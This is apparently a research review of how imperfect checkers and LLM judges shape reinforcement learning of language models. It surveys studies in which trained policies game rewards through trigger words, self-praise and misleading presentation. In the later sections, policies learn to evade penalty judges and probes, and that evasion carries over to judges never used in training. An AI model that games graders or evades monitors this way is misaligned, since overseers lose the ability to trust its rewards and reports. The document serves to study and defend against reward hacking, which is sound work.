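| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | J at the start | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | at least 0.84 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | at least 0.84 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | at least 0.92 | 89% |
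| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | at least 0.93 | 72% |

The values of J follow from the other figures. These checkers never reject a correct answer, so J is one minus the share of wrong answers that contain the phrase. About 80% of answers were wrong at the start, so a phrase found in 12.8% of all answers can appear in at most 16% of the wrong ones.

The checkers for "Reason step by" and "to the result" had nearly the same J, but one policy collapsed and the other reached 68%. The OLMo policy whose checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random did better than both, reaching 87%, even though that checker's J was only 0.5.

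A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse because it displaced correct work as it spread. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work and caused a plateau. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded away. They could have spread too, since the checker accepted every response containing them, but perhaps the policy learned to do the sums first, which earned the same reward. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so this experiment provides little evidence about behaviours as rare as hacking was in the early programming environment, where its rate was 0.09%.

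Two other experiments show even more clearly that J does not reliably predict the outcome. In one, the checker that had accepted approximate answers now accepted only those on one side of the right number. This halved the range of accepted errors and so raised J, but performance got worse, especially for OLMo. In the other, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. J was close to zero at the start, yet both policies eventually learned the task, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by causing the language detector to misclassify its answers.

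The effect of a judge error also depends on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two policies did not harm it. But accepting approximate answers, which only made the other two plateau, made this model collapse at most of the thresholds tested.

A patterned error does less damage if it doesn't occur every time. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. A trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, and an honest attempt earns more once the policy solves most problems. This fits the break-even condition, under which a judge can miss some instances of a hack and still deter it.

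Occasionally using a perfect checker also helped. When it was used at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Biases that take longer to find

In these arithmetic experiments, policies often found the error within the first few dozen steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines how long this takes. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses open-ended tasks that a language model scores against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. CHERRL records the two scores separately, so researchers can see when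 the policy starts collecting the bonus without improving its work.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each of four features on two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions. The odds ratio in the table compares how common each feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Rewarded feature | Instructions: exploited from | Odds ratio | Health: exploited from | Odds ratio |
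|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | – | step 68 | 1.02 |
| A fixed format | step 301 | 0.86 | never | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |

The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was already associated with good responses, probably because training on the real criteria also made the feature more common. This pattern is based on only six cases, but it also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

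Most features spread quickly once discovered, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. Even when asked to use it, Qwen3-4B could produce the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear, and a 400-step test of the judge that favoured it would have shown no exploitation. It also did the most damage. On the health benchmark, the policy trained with this judge scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge. The policies that exploited the other two features scored 43.2 and 44.4. Self-praise was also the most harmful feature on the instruction task. Its late appearance and greater harm are consistent with the role of conditional advantage, since a behaviour that seldom accompanies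 good work is reinforced less at first but displaces more good work if it takes over.

### Wrong answer keys and leaky tests

A perfect checking program can still make systematic errors if its answer key is wrong. *Spurious Rewards* also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made of the model's own wrong answers, and the model scored within 5 points on MATH-500 of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that key and found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained the same model again.

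Compared with training on a correct key, training on the cleaned set of wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on two sets of competition problems. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. With half the key wrong, several newer training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

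J predicts the results poorly here too. A key with only wrong answers rejects every correct response and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and the theory predicts collapse. Yet the policy finished above its starting accuracy. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, so the improvement probably came from formatting. A key of random answers has a J of about zero, which should leave the policy unchanged, but the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model.

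Zhu and Kang argue that randomly flipped rewards, as in the experiment by Lv and colleagues, poorly represent real checkers, which usually give the same verdict each time. Their wrong answer keys repeat the same error whenever a problem comes up. The model easily reproduces these errors because they are its own mistakes, and it earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong key than on the correct one.

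They also tested the effect of mistakes made by people. In a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, they found and corrected errors in 62%. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The losses measured in this paper and in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* are not so different, although the titles seem to contradict each other. A key that was 50% wrong lowered the MATH-500 score by a little over 3 points, while flipping 30% of groups lowered the MBPP score by about 2 points. The tasks and models differ, so these figures can't establish which kind of error is worse.

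Patterned errors can also be almost harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a preregistered experiment by Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, on the faulty tests that come with MBPP. These tests accepted 15.3% of the starting model's programs that a more thorough set rejected, although only about half of these extra passes were wrong on inspection. The faults raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them. One plausible reason is that each weak test accepts a different mistake, so no single behaviour works across many problems.

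Auditing sixteen responses per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrong acceptances. Plesner and colleagues treated MBPP's tests as an error-free checker, so their baseline probably contained some of these errors too.

### Which error costs more

The most direct comparison for random errors is between the two runs by Rad and colleagues with a J of 0.3. The policy solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when all were wrong acceptances. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their theoretical result on the final stage of training. But wrong rejections do more harm than wrong acceptances in that stage, the opposite of what they observed, and these runs ended long before reaching it.

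The mean-field equation for the start of training fits better. It predicts that if every problem had the average success rate of 12.8%, the policy would learn at 52% of the error-free speed with the wrong rejections and at 23% with the wrong acceptances. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the error-free gain. The match may be partly luck, because at a J of 0.7 the equation also predicts 52%, but the actual figure was 73%.

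In arithmetic, neither type of error was consistently more harmful. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the judge accepted a random half of wrong answers and 1.5 when it rejected half of correct ones, while OLMo lost 6.1 and 13.5 points respectively. Wrong rejections should matter more when most answers are correct, and OLMo reached a higher success rate, but such a large difference between the two models may have other causes.

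Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice that a checker should above all avoid wrong acceptances. The current version of the Plesner paper gives no general preference between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It includes 25 runs that combine five rates of wrong rejection with five rates of wrong acceptance, but the design can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

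Two independent random draws for each group determined whether all passes became failures and whether all failures became passes. If only one of these changes happens, every rollout gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. With error rates of 5% and 50%, 47.5% of groups are unchanged, 50% lose their signal and 2.5% are reversed, regardless of which error has which rate.

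The remaining differences between settings with swapped error rates therefore mostly reflect chance. The best score was 0.878 with 5% wrong rejections and 50% wrong acceptances, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. The order reversed at 15% and 50%, where the best score was 0.886 with 15% wrong rejections and 0.860 with 15% wrong acceptances.

The evidence is much clearer for errors that follow a pattern. In the arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections based on formatting lowered performance by at most 9 points, whereas accepting approximate answers or a trigger word lowered it by between 16 and 92. Patterned rejections tend to do less harm because a policy can avoid them by presenting correct work differently, while a policy that can exploit a patterned acceptance no longer needs to do correct work. Patterned rejections do lasting harm when the policy has no alternative. For example, if a checker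 rejects every correct answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject. A hack judge that always misses one kind of hack is therefore likely to do more harm than one that always flags one style of honest work, provided the policy can solve the task in another style.

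## Training experiments where the judge supplies the whole reward

When a language model's grades are the whole reward, any poor response that the judge overrates becomes a reward hack. Experimenters don't need to add errors, because the judge makes its own. Developers usually choose such a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set, but that accuracy only roughly predicts the quality of the trained policy.

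### Accuracy cut-offs for judges with an answer key

The clearest evidence linking a judge's accuracy to training results comes from judges that compare a response with a reference answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people checked each label. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K, using five different checkers. They tested the resulting policies on three other sets of mathematics problems.

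Half of the test responses are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. The fourth column averages each checker's accuracy on numbers and on mathematical expressions. The last column shows accuracy on a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two.

| Checker | Accuracy | J | Numbers and expressions | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 64.7% | 33.9% |
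| math-verify (a rule-based program) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 80.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 82.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 93.4% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 95.8% | 84.3% |

In Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yan and colleagues write more cautiously that weak judges "may even degrade" the policy.

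The weaker judges' errors probably followed patterns that training reinforced. Random errors can't easily explain a decline at 81% accuracy, because Qwen3-1.7B had a J of 0.62, and in theory random errors at that level should only slow learning.

The cut-offs are a weak guide to other settings. Two language models fall on each side of the boundary and none fall between 81% and 92%, so the boundary could be anywhere in that range. The experiment used one policy and one training set, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

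The accuracy figures also depend on the test set. Math-verify was 25 points behind Qwen3-4B on the main set but beat it on the harder one. In the harder set, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, almost matching Qwen3-4B's score. Math-verify's low score on the main set comes largely from multiple-choice and text answers, where it did little better than chance. Its accuracy on numbers and expressions is probably more relevant to mathematics training.

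An answer key matters even more. Without one, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and none of the 12 models in that comparison scored above 80.2%. All 12 would be harmful judges under the cut-offs, but those cut-offs come from training with an answer key and may not apply without one.

Gupta and Joshi cite two other cases in which accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. A checker far more accurate than math-verify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies.

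### A weak judge gets worse as the policy learns

Many open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect training.

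The first three numeric columns compare each judge with the panel's majority before training. The last column covers criteria that the judge newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. It gives the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
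| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The paper's "false-positive" and "false-negative" rates are shares of all criteria, since they and the agreement rate add up to 100%. The panel's scores suggest that the starting policy met about 25% of medical criteria and 30% of science criteria. If so, J was about 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one.

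The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is better evidence of hacking than the high share of wrong new credits. With constant error rates, the judge's average score would be the wrong-acceptance rate plus J times the true score, so both sets of scores should have levelled off together. The judge's errors must therefore have shifted in the policy's favour. A high share of wrong new credits can occur without hacking, because even a judge with constant random errors would newly credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint, and these would make up a growing share once real progress slowed.

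Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, diverged in the same way. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450. Larger policies had the same problem. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

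The policy trained with the weak judge still improved, by both HealthBench and the panel's scores. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.35 even though the judge and panel agreed on only 75.8% of criteria, well below VerifyBench's lower cut-off. One likely reason is that each reward averages about 26 criteria, so some errors cancel, whereas an error in a single right-or-wrong verdict reverses the whole reward.

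The comparison between judges is more reliable than the absolute error rates, because the panel makes mistakes too. On medical responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 (agreement on both passes and fails, out of 100) of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

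The paper proposes a way to detect the turning point without a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures the probability the same policy assigns to those responses without the rubric, relative to the probability with it. This relative probability rises as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. Across the four main runs, it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward didn't reveal the turning point, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

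### One run in sixteen

A judge can seem reliable for hundreds of training steps before a policy learns to exploit it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case from 16 runs combining four models with four reward mixtures. GPT-4o graded answers to general-knowledge questions against a reference answer. One run trained Qwen3-4B on these questions alone. Its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95%.

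The policy had not learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct. Only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. Su doesn't explain why judged accuracy on this sample was so much lower than on the training curve.

If every answer that doesn't contain the reference answer is wrong, GPT-4o wrongly accepted less than 1% of the starting model's bad answers in this sample and about 29% of the trained policy's. Some correct answers may be worded differently from the reference, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. Testing the judge on the starting model's answers would have given little warning of this increase.

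When the judge graded the policy's answers five times, it marked between 32.0% and 34.0% correct, and 95–97% of answers received the same grade every time. The errors were therefore systematic, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have removed them. The policy had learned a style of presentation that raised its grades from the judge. The same bias applied to answers from three other Qwen3-4B models. When Su changed only the presentation of those answers, their judged accuracy on the same questions rose by 11 to 12 points.

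Only one of the 12 runs that used this judge had such a takeover, which is too little evidence to show how often they happen. Su later switched to a judge with a shorter prompt and reports no takeovers in many more runs, but doesn't say how many and doesn't repeat the original run with the new judge. If takeovers happen in one run in 12, a developer would need about 35 more runs to have a 95% chance of seeing another.

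Chance can decide the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used the same binary judge and differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed. A short trial run can also miss a late takeover, such as that of self-praise in CHERRL.

### Judges that agree equally well but train different policies

Su's judge failed on responses that no test set had contained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a judge's agreement on a fixed test set predicts the results of training with that judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. These smaller judges then supplied the whole reward for policies based on three small models.

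The table gives agreement with the reference judge as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The figures are scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so they are not accuracies. "Copied reasoning" means the judge first learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
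| 14B, direct score with a rubric | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, copied reasoning, full length | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, copied reasoning, full length | 89.3 | High scores |

Three judges had an agreement of about 86, but the policies trained on them ranged from severe hacking to high scores. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, was among those that failed. Larger direct-scoring judges allowed a higher peak and delayed hacking, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't help at any of the four weights tested.

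Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it got its high scores by consistently misleading the judge instead of carrying out the request. The same strategy misled the reference judge, even after they rewrote that judge's instructions to target it. The policy's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, much as in Su's run.

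The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 judges by comparing responses, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

The smaller judges may have picked up some of the reference judge's blind spots by copying its reasoning. A policy that exploited those blind spots would then fool both judges, and its hacking would look like success. The direct-scoring judges may have looked worse only because the reference judge could recognise their mistakes. A judge can agree with the reference judge because it is right or because it shares the reference judge's errors, and agreement within a panel of judges is ambiguous in the same way.

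Judges that choose the better of two responses gave similar results. One that agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs led to obvious hacking. Another agreed on 94.8%, and the policy trained with it scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's difficult prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3, again by misleading the judge. Accuracy above VerifyBench's upper cut-off therefore didn't ensure real improvement on tasks without an answer key.

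### A strong judge cannot repair a bad rubric

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

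| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied of the criteria against errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

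This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with a better-balanced rubric. In the rubric-free comparison, the judges were also explicitly asked about conciseness and told to pay special attention to factual errors, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's responses lengthened less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

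Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss probably comes mostly from omissions in the rubrics, which a more accurate judge would not fix.

### When the judge only subtracts a penalty

A judge that penalises suspected hacks has the same weakness, because a policy can learn which hacks it misses. But the policy gains less by misleading the judge when a separate checker awards the task reward. In the programming environment that Wong and colleagues used, a failed honest attempt earns 0.5 even if the judge rates it excellent. A response can gain from the judge missing a hack only if it also passes the checker. If the judge missed every hack, a hack would earn 3.5, the same as with no judge. When the judge supplies the whole reward, the same failure disconnects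 the reward from the task.

The policy also has fewer early chances to learn to evade a penalty. A judge that grades everything affects every group of rollouts whose scores differ, so the policy can start learning what the judge rewards from the first step. But hacks can be so rare at first that the policy produces only one every few steps. This advantage disappears once hacking becomes common, because hacks that escape the penalty are then compared directly with hacks that don't.

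When errors are random, however, a judge used for a penalty must be more accurate than one that supplies the whole reward. A model could still learn a task slowly with a judge whose J is 0.3 as its only source of reward, but 0.3 is far below the penalty's break-even threshold of 0.65 in the programming environment.

VerifyBench's cut-offs of 81% and 92% shouldn't be targets for a penalty judge. They describe how well a judge matches answers to a key, while a penalty judge has to decide whether a response that passed the checker did the intended task. The lesson about rubrics also applies to a penalty judge. If its instructions don't count some kind of cheating as a hack, that cheating keeps its full reward however accurately the judge follows them.

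## Training experiments where a judge penalises suspected hacks

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct test of how accurate a penalty judge must be. In 670 training runs of Qwen3-4B, across the programming environment and two others, they compared real judges with simulated ones whose accuracy they set. The simulated judges did at least as well as real judges that had been more accurate before training.

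### What counts as a hacked run

Every setting had ten runs, each with a different random seed that changed the order of the problems. Runs in the programming environment lasted 400 steps. The policy answered without writing out its reasoning first, so a judge had only the answer to evaluate.

The three baselines were the model before training, a policy trained with the loophole closed, and a policy trained with the loophole open and no judge. An ideal judge would keep hacking as rare as it was before training and let the policy learn as much as it does with the loophole closed. Performance is the share of test problems the policy solves when the loophole is closed, which was about 12% for Qwen3-4B before training.

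A run counts as hacked if hacks come to outnumber correct responses, or if the policy degenerates, meaning its rate of correct answers falls below half the starting rate without any open hacking. A run can therefore count as clean even when 30% of responses are hacks, if the policy solves 35% of problems. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate of hacked runs precisely. Even if none of the ten is hacked, the true rate of hacked runs could be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

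### Simulated judges against real ones

Wong and colleagues simulated judges by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The real judges were Qwen3 235B and a deception probe trained on data unrelated to the programming problems. The table gives their error rates before training. The last column applies the break-even formula with a penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%. A positive number means hacking earns more reward than honest work.

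| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | Lead of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Simulated | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.40 | +0.75 |
| Simulated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | +1.95 |
| Probe | 76% | 49% | 9.6% | 0.41 | +0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.64 | +0.04 |

With the real judges, the policy hacked the reward in most runs. Policies trained with Qwen3 235B were slightly better at programming than the starting model, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse. Both groups were worse at programming than the policies trained with the loophole closed.

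The simulated judges with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved performance at least as well as the real judges. More accurate simulated judges led to less hacking and better performance, as the break-even condition predicts.

The condition can't explain why the simulated judges did so well compared with the real ones. The probe and the 70% accurate judge have almost the same J, so hacking should be equally advantageous under either. Qwen3 235B has a much higher J than the 70% accurate judge and should have done clearly better, but it didn't.

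### Why random errors did less harm

Only the real judges make patterned errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Under the 70% accurate judge, a hack receives an average reward of 1.40 throughout training. Under Qwen3 235B, the average starts at 1.48 but can rise towards the full 3.50.

In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%, apparently in percentage points. Some of that fall would have happened without any evasion, because the mix of responses changed. A little over a third of the responses in the original test were hacks, and Qwen3 235B makes more mistakes on hacks than on honest work. If every response became a hack and the miss rate stayed at 32.7%, accuracy would drop 18 points, from 85.7% to 67.3%. At least 25 points therefore come from the judge making more errors on the same kinds of response.

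The hacks became harder to catch when the judge took part in training. Long training alone doesn't explain those errors, because the hacks in the original test came from policies that had trained for 400 steps with no judge, and Qwen3 235B caught two thirds of them.

To find out what had changed, Wong and colleagues had a language model list recurring features of the responses, then tested whether each was linked to the judge catching a hack. Of the 70 features, 37 showed a statistically significant link, while chance alone would produce three or four. The tests are approximate because responses from the same run are not independent.

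Each feature was only weakly linked to whether the judge caught a hack, with correlations no stronger than 0.17 among features found in more than 1% of hacks. The feature most strongly linked to being caught appeared in 42% of hacks without a judge and only 6% with one, as expected if the policies were learning to evade the judge. But the feature most strongly linked to escaping also fell, from 90% to 64%. The policies seem to have made many small changes instead of finding one major weakness in the judge, so correcting the judge for a single feature would probably recover little accuracy.

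The 70% accurate judge may also have suppressed hacking because it penalises more honest responses than the probe does. When no response is a hack, it penalises about 77 in each batch of 256, compared with about 25 for the probe. Through GRPO's rescaling, these penalties shrink the updates that would reinforce a hack. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

### Judges with similar accuracy but different results

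GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally good judges before training, with J values of 0.63 and 0.64. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than the starting model. GLM 5.1 is larger, with 754 billion parameters to Qwen3's 235 billion, and Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy and allow less hacking.

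They conclude that accuracy before training does not predict how well a judge works during training. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are weaker evidence for this than the other two judges. Both started above the break-even threshold, so any success they had could just as easily come from their lower error rates as from greater capability. Four judges are too few to separate the two explanations. Robustness matters most for judges such as GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B that start very near the threshold, where a small change in accuracy determines whether hacking increases expected reward.

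Asking the judge to reason before scoring did not reliably help. With reasoning, Qwen3 235B was more accurate at the end of training, but GLM 5.1 was less accurate. GLM 5.1 did worse on a kind of response that it had judged comparatively well without reasoning.

### Evasion that carries over to other judges

A developer could try to detect evasion with a second judge that plays no part in training. Wong and colleagues tested this by giving three other judges the responses from the three runs trained with Qwen3 235B. The last column below shows how far accuracy would fall if every response became a hack and each judge's miss rate stayed the same.

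| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval | Fall if only the mix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 43% | – | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% | 3 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% | 5 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% | 18 points |

A change in the mix of responses can't explain the falls for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, so the policies had become better at fooling judges they had never trained against. The result for GLM 5.1 is less certain because its interval includes 18 points.

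If a developer had relied on Kimi K2.5 as an independent check, the judge's accuracy would have fallen from 92% to about 60%. This is further evidence that models from different companies share blind spots. However, all four judges used the same instructions, which may have given them some of the same weaknesses. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the effect.

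### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and the threshold for a flag, and compared a fixed penalty with a graded one, which grows with the judge's score. To put all these settings on one scale, they measured the average ratio of the penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking began.

Stronger penalties on this scale correlated with less hacking (−0.65). Small penalties and strict thresholds did not reduce hacking. With these settings, the policy learned the hack without first learning to evade the judge, because hacking still increased its reward despite an occasional light penalty.

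The break-even formula gives the same picture for the probe. The table uses its error rates before training and a solve rate of 35%.

| Threshold | Penalty | J | A hack earns | An honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.0 | 0.12 | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Loose | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Middle | 6.0 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

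Loosening the threshold narrows hacking's reward advantage but also cuts the reward for honest work by more than two thirds. Of these settings, only the penalty of 6.0 gives honest work a higher reward than hacking.

The graded version of that penalty caused a different failure. In four of the ten runs that used it at double weight, the policy degenerated and gave only wrong answers that the probe did not flag. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every response. At double weight, the average penalty at the start was close to 3.0, the full reward for a correct solution. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success therefore earned about −1.9 on average, while a program that compiled, did nothing and avoided the penalty earned about 0.5.

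Wong and colleagues count degeneration as a form of evasion because the useless answers spread by escaping the penalty. In their example, nearly all the flagged responses were false alarms, so a more accurate probe might have prevented the collapse with the same penalty.

A graded penalty also gives the policy more information about the judge, because every small reduction in a response's score raises the reward slightly, whereas a fixed penalty changes only when the score crosses the threshold. For probes, stronger penalties were weakly correlated (magnitude 0.24) with a larger shift in the policy's internal activity away from the pattern that the probe detects.

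The evidence on the effect of penalty size comes mainly from probes. Qwen3 235B's scores were close together, so its average penalty never exceeded 15% of the rest of the reward, which is too narrow a range to show much.

### Screening out every hack was not enough

Screening gives the policy less information about the judge than a penalty does. When the judge was a probe, screening completely prevented the shift in internal activity. The policy still learned to hack, because hacks that the probe missed from the start remained in training and became more common. With language-model judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

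When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, the model still hacked in four of ten runs. But in *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 version of the study with three seeds per setting, a penalty based on perfect labels kept hacking near zero.

The study's narrow definition of a hack explains this. A response that replaces the tests but also solves the problem doesn't count as a hack, so it stays in training with its full reward, and the policy can learn to replace the tests routinely. Once it does so in most responses, every wrong solution that passes the replacement tests is a hack. Screening removes these hacks from training but doesn't discourage the policy from producing them.

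A judge with a looser threshold also flags many of the responses that replace the tests without meeting the strict definition. Wong and colleagues therefore combined screening with looser thresholds in their later designs. Looser thresholds also cause more false alarms, which shrink the batch. If the judge flags half of all responses, each update uses half as much data, and any hack the judge misses has more influence on that update.

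### Easier problems

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a judge. Policies hacked in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. Chance could explain this gap (exact test, p ≈ 0.09), but hacking also started an average of 70 steps later on the easy set, a highly significant difference. Policies trained on the easy set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems.

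When Wong and colleagues extended the runs with the easy set from 400 to 800 steps, hacking rates and performance hardly changed, so the easy set did more than delay hacking.

Without a judge, a hack earns more reward than an honest attempt on both sets, so the break-even condition predicts hacking on both. The size of each update offers a better explanation. A lone hack among fifteen failed honest attempts gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of those attempts succeed instead, the hack and each successful attempt get only +0.88, which may be too weak for a rare hack to ever become common.

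Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a judge or probe. The break-even condition does apply to those runs, since a higher solve rate lowers the J that a judge needs. But the policy learns nothing from problems it always solves.

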